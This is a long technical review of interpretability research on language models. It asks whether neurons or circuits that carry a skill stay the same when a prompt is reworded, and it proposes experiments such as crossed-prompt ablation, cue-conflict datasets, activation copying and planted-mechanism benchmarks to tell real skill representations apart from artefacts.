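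Circuits can look different and still do the same work, so it matters whether a circuit found on one variant of a task explains the model's behaviour on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this and found that it often doesn't. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Such pairs turned up in all three models on a task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

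*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared sentences of this type that name Mary first with ones that name John first. Head 2 in layer 3 carried nearly the same signal under one order as head 7 in layer 4 did under the other. This combines redundancy with a change of path, since a different head carries the same information. In the reverse case, one head kept its role of moving the right name into the answer, but its signals under the two orders pointed in partly opposite directions. A probe trained on that head's signal under one order could fail under the other even though the head's role had not changed.

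Other studies found more sharing between prompts. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the heads and feed-forward layers in a circuit overlapped by more than 45% after every rewording, even when the rewording changed many of the connections between them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompting shared an average of 73% of what it calls lexical task heads, and that these heads produced the same outputs under both styles. That is far more sharing than Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and worked examples, probably because the two studies selected different kinds of heads. Whether a prompt seems to change the path depends partly on which components a researcher examines.

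### Superposition and the turn away from neurons

Neurons with several unrelated jobs have influenced the field most, because a theory called superposition predicts that they are common. According to the theory, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart".

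The two activations give a point on a plane, and the five concepts are directions on that plane, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". The reading for a concept is how far the point lies in its direction. If only "dog" is present, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so "dog" is clearly the highest. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, each reads only 0.19 while "apple" reads 0.62, so the network would mistake the pair for an apple.

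Such mistakes do little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, any two appear together in only 0.01%. Astral Codex Ten describes a small network that Anthropic's researchers trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons, so it had to use some strategy of this kind.

If concepts share neurons in this way, one neuron's activation is a mixture that a reader can't interpret alone. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

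f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Because f is longer than x, "dog", "heart" and "apple" can each have their own feature. If this works, a text about a dog and a heart activates those two features and leaves the "apple" feature at zero.

Anthropic first tried this on a single-layer model and later extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. But Arora and colleagues point out that autoencoders rebuild the activations imperfectly and that a concept can split across several learned features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and now puts more effort into work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months.

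### The 2026 case for neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", then kept the top ones working and fixed the rest at their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured

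faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the intact model − gap with nothing)

The gap is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. If it is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.4 when every neuron is fixed and 3.64 when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed, faithfulness is (3.64 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. These circuits were about as small as ones built from sparse autoencoder features.

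The same 100 neurons don't necessarily handle every sentence. Arora and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of four sentence types, though they counted one neuron at two token positions as two units. In GPT-2 small, templates for the same kind of task led to different circuits.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 that were easy to interpret, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. They then rescaled one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities, and in most cases could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the neuron plays the same causal role for different cities, but all 50 questions had the same form.

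In October 2026, Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. A well-known circuit in an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

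The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. According to the essay, when a neuron seems to mix jobs, it is mostly because its original job expanded during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron should keep responding when a prompt is reworded to spell out the abbreviation.

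Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately allows each pole to have a different job. For example, the positive pole might respond to praise and the negative pole to file names. Both are easy to interpret, but a prompt that mentions a file could push the activation below zero and reverse the sign of the neuron's output. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one job on each side, though the two jobs may be unrelated.

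Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, selected anew each time the model ran, raised its loss by only 2.9%, so the model's performance depends mostly on the strongest activations.

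Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs. Modes are a good way to describe prompt dependence, because a new wording could move a neuron from one mode to another without changing its weights. Counting a skill neuron's modes doesn't measure how often this happens.

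Their research agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison for a skill neuron, because a description such as "film reviews" would separate reviews from random web pages even if the neuron fired equally for praise and complaint.

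Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the hidden state, not only at what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept under one prompt and an unrelated one under the next. That is less likely because a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, but the multiple can be positive or negative, and later layers may use the vector differently in different contexts.

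They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them. This is to be expected if several interpretable neurons contribute to recalling a fact, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that different wordings of a fact lead to different neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training a probe, by reading what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches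 on. On this description, a neuron adds a fixed vector, and the prompt matters mainly by changing when and how strongly the neuron adds it.

### Objections to the new case

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reported a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

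| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from setting the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% of the model's original loss, which is usually lower in larger models. The permitted rise is 0.087 for a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.0. Still, this difference is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

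These numbers are compatible with the circuits of 100 neurons because the two tests measured different things. Arora and colleagues kept all other neurons at their average activations, and the circuit had to preserve only one choice, such as "is" or "are". inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero, and the remaining neurons had to preserve the model's predictions in general. A small circuit can therefore control one decision while hundreds of thousands of other neurons provide the conditions it depends on. If a new prompt changes those conditions, the circuit may stop working.

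Another objection is that neurons in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective only on the tokens that the model sends to them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from how the tokens are sorted. This may not be true of the model Goodfire studied, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

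Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, reached a conclusion between the two sides. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. The number of these neurons grew roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7, where N is the total number of neurons. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, a smaller share of the total. As models grew, Rosetta neurons became more selective, while the rest continued to respond to a mix of inputs.

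Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of superposition. They rank concepts by how much each helps the model predict, give the concept at rank r the importance w_r ∝ r^(−β), and assume that the network maximises

Σ w_r × log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

s_r is how cleanly some neuron isolates concept r, and κN is the network's total capacity for isolating concepts. The logarithm means that the first improvement to a concept helps more than later ones. The best solution gives important concepts clean neurons and leaves the others mixed, and the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β). The observed growth fits values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

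On this account, whether a skill neuron does only one job depends on how useful the skill was in training. Judging sentiment might well have its own neurons, while a rarer skill would have to share neurons with other skills. However, selectivity in language models was measured by whether a neuron's output favours a small set of tokens, so a neuron that mainly passes information to later neurons could have one clear job and still count as mixed.

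Two neurons that seem to do the same job on one dataset can perform very differently on another. Dravid and colleagues took a Rosetta neuron and an ordinary neuron from Pythia-6.9B that both responded to JavaScript in a general collection of text. They then used each to pick out JavaScript functions from a new collection with several programming languages. The Rosetta neuron did this almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. The ordinary neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection, because it responded to web programming more broadly.

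testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related complaint about Goodfire's work, that the choice of prompts and documents decides how interpretable a model appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem with explanations of hidden-state coordinates. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on strange tokens, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass safety training. It also suggests asking whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt. The objection is fair, though it is a request for evidence and not a demonstration that the neurons fail on such texts. Ordinary rewordings of one instruction belong on the list too.

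### Readable neurons and moving skills

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a skill could still use different neurons for different inputs. A neuron for the word "dreadful" and another for the word "tedious" would both be easy to interpret and would keep their jobs under any prompt, but a model would need different ones for different reviews. Li and Subramani counted a neuron as recurring if it mattered in only half of the examples, yet recurring neurons were still a small part of what mattered in any one example. Their share was below 2% when the cut-off was 75%, and practically zero when it was 85%.

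One response is to choose neurons separately for each question instead of looking for a fixed set. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) first tested a fixed set in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. They ranked the neurons in each layer by average activation on the training questions. They then multiplied the activations of the top 100 by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2, in the 21 layers where this had helped on a separate set of questions. Overall accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, with a gain of 5.3 points in chemistry and a loss of 5.0 points in philosophy.

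They then trained a small network, called a gate, to set the multipliers for each question. It reads a layer's activations at the last token of the question and gives each neuron the multiplier

c = 1 + α / (1 + e^(−g))

g is the gate's score for that neuron and α limits the strength of the change. The model's own weights stay frozen. With the gate, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 6.9 points, from 31.4% to 38.4%. In six other models, the gains were between 1.1 and 4.6 points.

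The gate's larger gain may have causes other than choosing neurons separately for each question. The gate learned its multipliers from correct answers, while the researchers set the fixed ones by hand. It could also adjust every feed-forward neuron instead of 500 per layer. Training one fixed set of multipliers the same way would be a fairer comparison. The gate's benefits also didn't carry over to every test. After training on MMLU-Pro, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 4.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but lowered it by 2.3 points on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

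Neurons also overlapped more between related subjects than between unrelated ones, especially in the middle layers. The early layers used many of the same neurons for every subject. Pan and colleagues selected these neurons for high activation, but Dai and colleagues found that activation is a poor guide to a neuron's effect. Pan and colleagues' questions differed in content as well as wording, so the results don't show whether two phrasings of one question need different neurons.

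## Which experiments would tell a real skill representation from an artefact?

A researcher testing whether two phrasings of a question need different neurons has to change the phrasing and keep the questions the same. Even then, a neuron can rank near the top under both phrasings for at least four reasons. It may be a stable unit of the skill that the model uses to judge sentiment under any wording. It may be one of many interchangeable neurons that carry the same signal. It may detect a superficial cue that usually accompanies the answer, such as the word "brilliant" in a film review. Or its high rank may be selection noise, which would disappear on new reviews.

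The designs in this section are proposals, except where a published study is named. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Stable unit | Interchangeable neuron | Cue detector | Selection noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed design, prediction | Good under every prompt | Good under every prompt | Good while the cue is present | Near chance on new items |
| Crossed design, ablation | More damage than controls under every prompt | Little more damage than correlated neurons | Damage only if the model uses the cue | No more damage than controls |
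| Normalised overlap | Near 1, with a high ceiling | Near 1, but with a low ceiling | Near 1 while the cue is present | Meaningless, because the ceiling is near chance |
| Cue against answer | Follows the answer | Follows the answer | Follows the cue | Follows neither |
| Copying activations | Answer follows these neurons more than correlated ones | Answer follows correlated neurons just as well | Answer follows the cue, if the model uses it | Answer doesn't change |
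| Planted model of this kind | Search finds the planted neurons every time | Search finds different members of the group | Search finds the cue neuron | Search should report nothing |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a hundred near-identical neurons might all respond to "brilliant". One experiment is therefore rarely enough.

### Choosing under one prompt, testing under another

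The crossed design tests predictive and causal transfer together. For film reviews, it could go as follows:

1. Write four families of prompts, such as questions, commands, worked examples and requests for a star rating. Give each family several wordings and keep one of them for testing.
2. Split the reviews in half. On one half, choose the top 100 neurons separately for each family, measuring activations at the last token before the answer.
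3. On the other half, test each set of neurons under all four families with the unused wordings. Record accuracy with the old threshold and direction, and AUROC.
4. Fix each set at its average activation under the test prompt and count the model's mistakes. Repeat this with control neurons matched for layer, activation, output size and correlation with one another.

This gives a grid of 16 combinations. For neurons chosen under prompt p and tested under prompt q,

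causal transfer = (extra damage under q from p's neurons) / (extra damage under q from q's own neurons)

Extra damage is the accuracy with the controls ablated minus the accuracy with the chosen neurons ablated. If, under the star-rating prompt, that prompt's own neurons do 12 points of extra damage and the question prompt's neurons do 9, transfer is 9/12, or 0.75. A neuron that serves the skill under only one prompt would show high transfer when p and q are the same and low transfer when they differ.

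Cavus and colleagues filled in a similar grid for prediction, using collections of questions instead of prompts. The table gives each sparse probe's AUROC for false answers in Gemma 3 4B.

| Neurons chosen on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedical | Tested on search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedical | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Search engine | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

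Biomedical questions are easier for every probe, so the trivia probe's higher score on them (0.87, against 0.81 on trivia) doesn't show that it works better there. The biomedical probe reaches 0.97 on the same questions. Scores should therefore be compared down a column, where the test stays the same. The last column shows that a collection's own neurons aren't always the best ones for it.

The closest published test of prediction across rewordings uses whole hidden states rather than individual neurons. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) modelled how Llama3-8B-Instruct's hidden states change when the prompt asks about a story's emotion instead of its topic. In most layers, the change was largely the same for three rewordings of the emotion question. Individual neurons could still differ between rewordings, because many combinations of neurons can produce the same hidden state.

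The choice of ablation can spoil the crossed design. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capitals in Qwen3-0.6B. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. These results held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

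A group of neurons like this would pass every causal test in the grid if the tests used zeroing. Mean ablation would show that it is an artefact, because fixing a nearly constant activation at its average changes almost nothing.

Even with good controls, the crossed design can't rule out a cue that is present under every prompt. It can't rule out interchangeable neurons either, unless the controls include neurons closely correlated with the chosen ones.

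### Correcting overlap for chance and sampling

Selection stability needs a scale that takes account of both luck and the noise in repeating a search. One option is

normalised overlap = (observed − chance) / (split-half ceiling − chance)

A value of 0 means two prompts share no more neurons than random sets would, and a value of 1 means changing the prompt alters the set of neurons no more than changing the reviews does.

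If two sets of 100 neurons from RoBERTa-base, chosen under different prompts, share 46 neurons, their Jaccard overlap is 46/154, or 0.299. If searches on two halves of the reviews under one prompt share 67, the ceiling is 67/133, or 0.504. Subtracting the chance overlap of about 0.001 from both gives a normalised overlap of 0.298/0.503, or 0.59. Changing the prompt therefore does reduce stability, but by less than the raw 0.299 suggests.

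*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports all three ingredients for connections in circuits, with chance overlap between 0.5% and 6.8%. When Qwen2.5-7B judged sentence similarity, the normalised overlap was about 0.78 after a rewording and about 0.4 after the researchers also renamed the labels. For inference, the rewording gives 1.2, which is above the supposed maximum because the two wordings can share sentences, while the samples compared to set that maximum cannot.

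Choosing neurons on half A under one wording and on half B under the other would fix this. Both comparisons would then use different sentences, but only one would also change the wording. Averaging over several random splits would reduce the noise.

Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 36,864 would share few neurons, but larger sets can share many by chance. *SelectInfer* (2026) compared the 40% most active neurons in each layer and found an overlap of 58.6% to 69.5% between groups of prompts for the same task, and 24% to 26% between tasks. Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of 25%, because they would share 16% of all neurons and together cover 64%. If *SelectInfer* used this measure, the overlap between tasks is no more than expected by chance and doesn't support the paper's interpretation that tasks reuse some neurons.

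The ratio becomes unreliable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.020 and chance at 0.001, a change of 0.010 in the observed overlap changes the ratio by about 0.5, so papers should also report the ceiling. A low ceiling may reflect interchangeable neurons or noise. To tell them apart, a researcher could also count two neurons as a match if their activations correlate above 0.9 on new reviews. The overlap would then rise substantially if the neurons are interchangeable, but stay low if the cause is noise.

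High overlap doesn't establish that a skill representation is real either, because the same component can function differently in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* notes that an attention head shared between tasks often produces a different output for each.

### Making the cue disagree with the answer

If positive words appear in 92% of positive reviews and 8% of negative ones, a neuron that detects such words will classify 92% of reviews correctly, matching the best skill neuron for SST-2. Only reviews whose words suggest the wrong sentiment can distinguish a neuron that represents sentiment from one that detects positive words. For example, "A brilliant cast can't save this film" is negative despite the word "brilliant", and "Nothing about it is dull" is positive despite the word "dull".

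The researcher should choose the neuron, threshold and direction on ordinary reviews and keep them fixed for the new reviews. A pure word detector will then get nearly every conflicting review wrong. If the search could reverse the direction, as predictivity allows, the same neuron would score nearly 100% and look like an excellent sentiment neuron.

The last-digit neuron that Zhao and colleagues found in arithmetic problems needs a similar test. Their example is 56510 × 52373, which equals 2,959,598,230. Either the last digit or the length is enough to rule out the two wrong options they print, 16619555 and 204563610029, which have 8 and 12 digits while the answer has 10. Giving every option the same last digit would leave the length as a clue, so a good test varies both.

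| Example of a wrong option | Can the last digit rule it out? | Can length rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 16,619,555 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,961,498,235 | Yes | No |
| 29,614,980 | No | Yes |
| 2,961,498,230 | No | No |

Each problem should appear in four versions, with all the wrong options in a version of the same type. The wrong options can be ruled out by either last digit or length in the first version, only by last digit in the second, only by length in the third, and by neither in the fourth. Zhao and colleagues' neuron had its lowest activations on problems with the shortcut. If the neuron detects the last-digit shortcut, its activation should stay low in the first two versions and rise in the others. If it detects length, its activation should be low in the first and third.

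The researcher could check whether the neuron instead tracks the model's confidence by comparing problems from the second and third versions on which the model has the same loss. The neuron's activation should be about the same on both if it tracks confidence, but should still differ if it tracks the last digit.

Ablation would then show whether the model uses the shortcut. If it does, disturbing the neuron should lower the probability of the right answer in the second version but not in the fourth. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a model with 1.8 billion parameters may already score at chance in the fourth version.

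Giving every choice the same last digit removes the cue but doesn't make it point to a wrong answer, since the correct product always has the correct last digit. To make the cue conflict with the answer, the test needs a "none of these" option. Suppose the correct product ends in 0 but isn't listed, and the choices are 2,961,498,230; 2,961,498,235; 2,961,498,237; and "none of these". A solver who checks only the last digit picks the first number, while one who multiplies picks "none of these". The test also needs problems where "none of these" is available but wrong, in case the model tends to pick or avoid that option regardless of the problem.

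These tests can rule out only the cues that a researcher has thought of. They also change the data, so a neuron might fail because the new examples are unusual, not because it tracks the cue. New examples written in the same style, but with the cue and the answer in agreement, would help check this.

### Copying activations between wordings

Unlike ablation, copying activations from one prompt to another can show whether the neurons carry the answer itself. For example, a researcher could record the chosen neurons' activations while running the model on a positive review with the question "Is this review positive or negative?" The researcher would then run the model on a negative review with the question "Did the reviewer like the film?", replacing those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If the neurons carry sentiment in the same way under both wordings, the answer should move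 from "no" towards "yes".

Threshold drift complicates this. In the earlier example of drift, a neuron's average was 1.1 under the old prompt and 2.1 under the new one. A positive review had an activation of 1.8 under the old prompt. Copied unchanged, 1.8 is below the new average and would look negative. A better value is

new activation = average under the recipient's wording + (donor's activation − average under the donor's wording)

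This gives 2.1 + (1.8 − 1.1), or 2.8, which is exactly that review's activation under the new prompt.

The experiment needs four comparisons:

- a donor with the same label as the recipient, to measure how often copying disrupts the answer anyway
- a donor with the opposite label under the recipient's own wording, to show how much the neurons can do without a change of prompt
- the same copy using unselected neurons that correlate closely with the chosen ones
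- copies from negative reviews into positive ones, in case any disturbance makes the model say "yes"

If 35% of answers flip when the donor prompt is worded differently from the original, 50% when it is worded the same way, and 5% when it has the same label, the neurons keep (35 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 67%, of their effect when the wording changes. If the correlated neurons flip just as many answers, the skill isn't tied to the chosen neurons.

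Yavuz ran a related experiment on two-step questions, in models with one to two billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. With greedy decoding, the models then began their answer with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons from the same layers never changed which of the two answers the model ranked higher.

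Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four to eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This supports the idea of interchangeable neurons, although such pairs were much more common when the model's initial preference was weak.

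The same neurons also had an effect when the question was reworded. Across all subsets, the median rank correlation between the effects under the two wordings was 0.97 to 0.98. Some correlation is expected because larger subsets tend to have larger effects under any wording. If the 12 effects were all positive, varied by half their average and were unrelated between wordings, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The actual figure is well above that, so the neurons' relative importance probably carries over to the new wording. The correlation doesn't measure whether the total effect stays as large.

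This is among the most direct evidence that a fixed set of feed-forward neurons keeps a causal role after a prompt is reworded. But it concerns facts, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last token. The chosen neurons may also have disrupted the original answer while carrying the new one. Using activations from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate step. Yavuz did not use correlated neurons as a control.

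Copying between formats can also give different results in each direction. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* also ran its copying test in reverse, from yes-or-no prompts into rating prompts. On the task of judging answers from other models, the reverse test changed 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, while the original test changed 22% of its verdicts. The 22% figure comes from few examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying a positive grammar verdict into a rating prompt lowered the average expected rating from 2.29 to 1.65.

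If copying the activations doesn't change the answer, that doesn't prove the neurons lost their role, because the activations may carry the judgement in a form that the rest of the model can't use under the new prompt. If copying them does change the answer, the neurons can influence it, but other neurons may be able to as well.

### Testing the method on planted mechanisms

Nobody knows which neurons hold a skill in an ordinary language model. A researcher who plants the mechanism for a skill in known neurons can count how often a method finds the wrong ones.

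*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. One program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", which for "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the finished model, a feed-forward layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. Because the tool sets every weight, a researcher can work out what every neuron does and check whether a probe finds the right ones.

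Most weights and activations in these models are zero, unlike in trained models. Lindner and colleagues call tests on them a minimum requirement, not a full validation. Compressing the models with further training can also change a planted mechanism while the model's answers stay right. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a model for sorting numbers, it was still almost perfectly accurate, but it stored each number's target position differently from the original program.

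In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the models more realistic by training ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs. When they copied a planted component's activations from one input to another, the output had to change as the program predicted, but copying any other component's activations had to leave the output unchanged. The collection has 86 models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also lists a set of 121 programs written by GPT-4, from which InterpBench took 59.

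The benchmark has already separated methods that earlier tests could not tell apart. On 16 models, a method that removes connections one at a time found the planted connections more reliably than one that learns which parts to mask (p ≈ 0.0004). A simple gradient method did poorly, probably because training to perfection left the models with tiny gradients. A version that adds up gradients along a path did about as well as removing connections. The search for knowledge neurons also adds up gradients along a path, so this result is mildly encouraging for it.

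Gupta and colleagues also found that only the planted components mattered under mean ablation, but that others seemed to matter under zeroing, which is another reason not to rely on zeroing alone. However, their models are very small and each does a single task. The known mechanism also consists of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so these models can't show whether a search picks the right neurons within a layer.

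In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) wrote a new piece of information into a small set of weights in a real language model and checked whether different methods could find it. All the methods could to some extent, and ones adapted from network pruning did well. But they also found that even successful methods picked neurons that weren't specific to one memorised text.

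A benchmark for skill neurons could combine these approaches. Using the training method behind InterpBench on individual neurons, a researcher would build 20 small models for each of the four explanations:

- ten neurons that carry the skill under every prompt
- a hundred near-copies that share it
- neurons that respond to a cue
- feed-forward neurons with no information about the label, with attention doing the task instead

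The researcher would then run the whole procedure without knowing which model is which. Suppose the procedure picks 20 neurons in a model with ten planted ones, and its picks include eight of those ten. It has missed 20% of the planted neurons, and 60% of its picks are wrong. If it never mistakes a cue model for a skill model in 20 tries, the true error rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even if error rates are low in small models, they could be higher in large ones, where skills may be much more entangled.

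### How many examples

Ablation and copying both compare two answers to the same question, so McNemar's test fits them. It counts only the items on which one answer is right and the other wrong. If d is the share of such items and δ is the drop in accuracy, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level is about

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

For a drop of 3 points when 10% of answers change between right and wrong, n is about 870. In a typical sample of that size, about 57 answers would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

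| Drop to detect | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |

The test should compare the chosen neurons with the controls. Cavus and colleagues found a one-point difference between chosen and random neurons in Gemma, using 500 questions and five random seeds. Confirming a difference that small would take thousands of questions. Their p-value of 0.026 for MedGemma probably pools the five runs, because a 0.9-point drop in 500 questions is four or five answers. If the runs reused the same questions, the answers weren't independent and the true p-value is higher.

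The adversarial datasets in Ackermann and Ohmer's study are smaller still. If 10% of answers change, a test with 148 examples can reliably detect a drop of about 7 points, and one with 78 examples a drop of about 10 points.

A study needs several sets of control neurons, because a single set might be unusual and testing more questions wouldn't correct for that. It needs at least 19 sets to reach the 5% significance level, since the chosen neurons then have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage by luck. A study that tests many combinations of prompts also needs a stricter significance level or a few comparisons fixed in advance.

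### An order for limited compute

A sensible first step is to run the code on one Tracr model. This takes little time and would reveal errors such as switching off an output coordinate instead of a neuron.

The next step is to save the activations under every prompt. For RoBERTa-base, 2,000 reviews under 12 wordings take about 3.5 gigabytes at one token position per review. The researcher can then compute normalised overlap and the prediction half of the crossed design without running the model again. If the chosen neurons predict no better than chance on new reviews, the project can stop. If they predict well but the ceiling is low, the later tests should treat correlated neurons as a group.

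The next experiment to run uses reviews in which the cue conflicts with the correct answer, because a few hundred of these are enough to expose a neuron that gets most of them wrong. Writing the reviews takes longer than running the model on them.

Ablation takes many more runs. Testing four chosen sets of neurons, each with one control, under four prompts on 870 reviews takes about 31,000 runs, including those of the intact model. With 19 controls per set, the total is about 282,000. A researcher could start with one control per set and add the others only for the most important pairs of prompts. Copying should come next, for pairs where ablation has a clear effect, because copying needs the most controls and is the hardest to interpret when it fails.

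The full set of planted models can wait unless the aim is to recommend the method to others. In that case, it should come before any claim about a large model, because the method's error rate is unknown without it.
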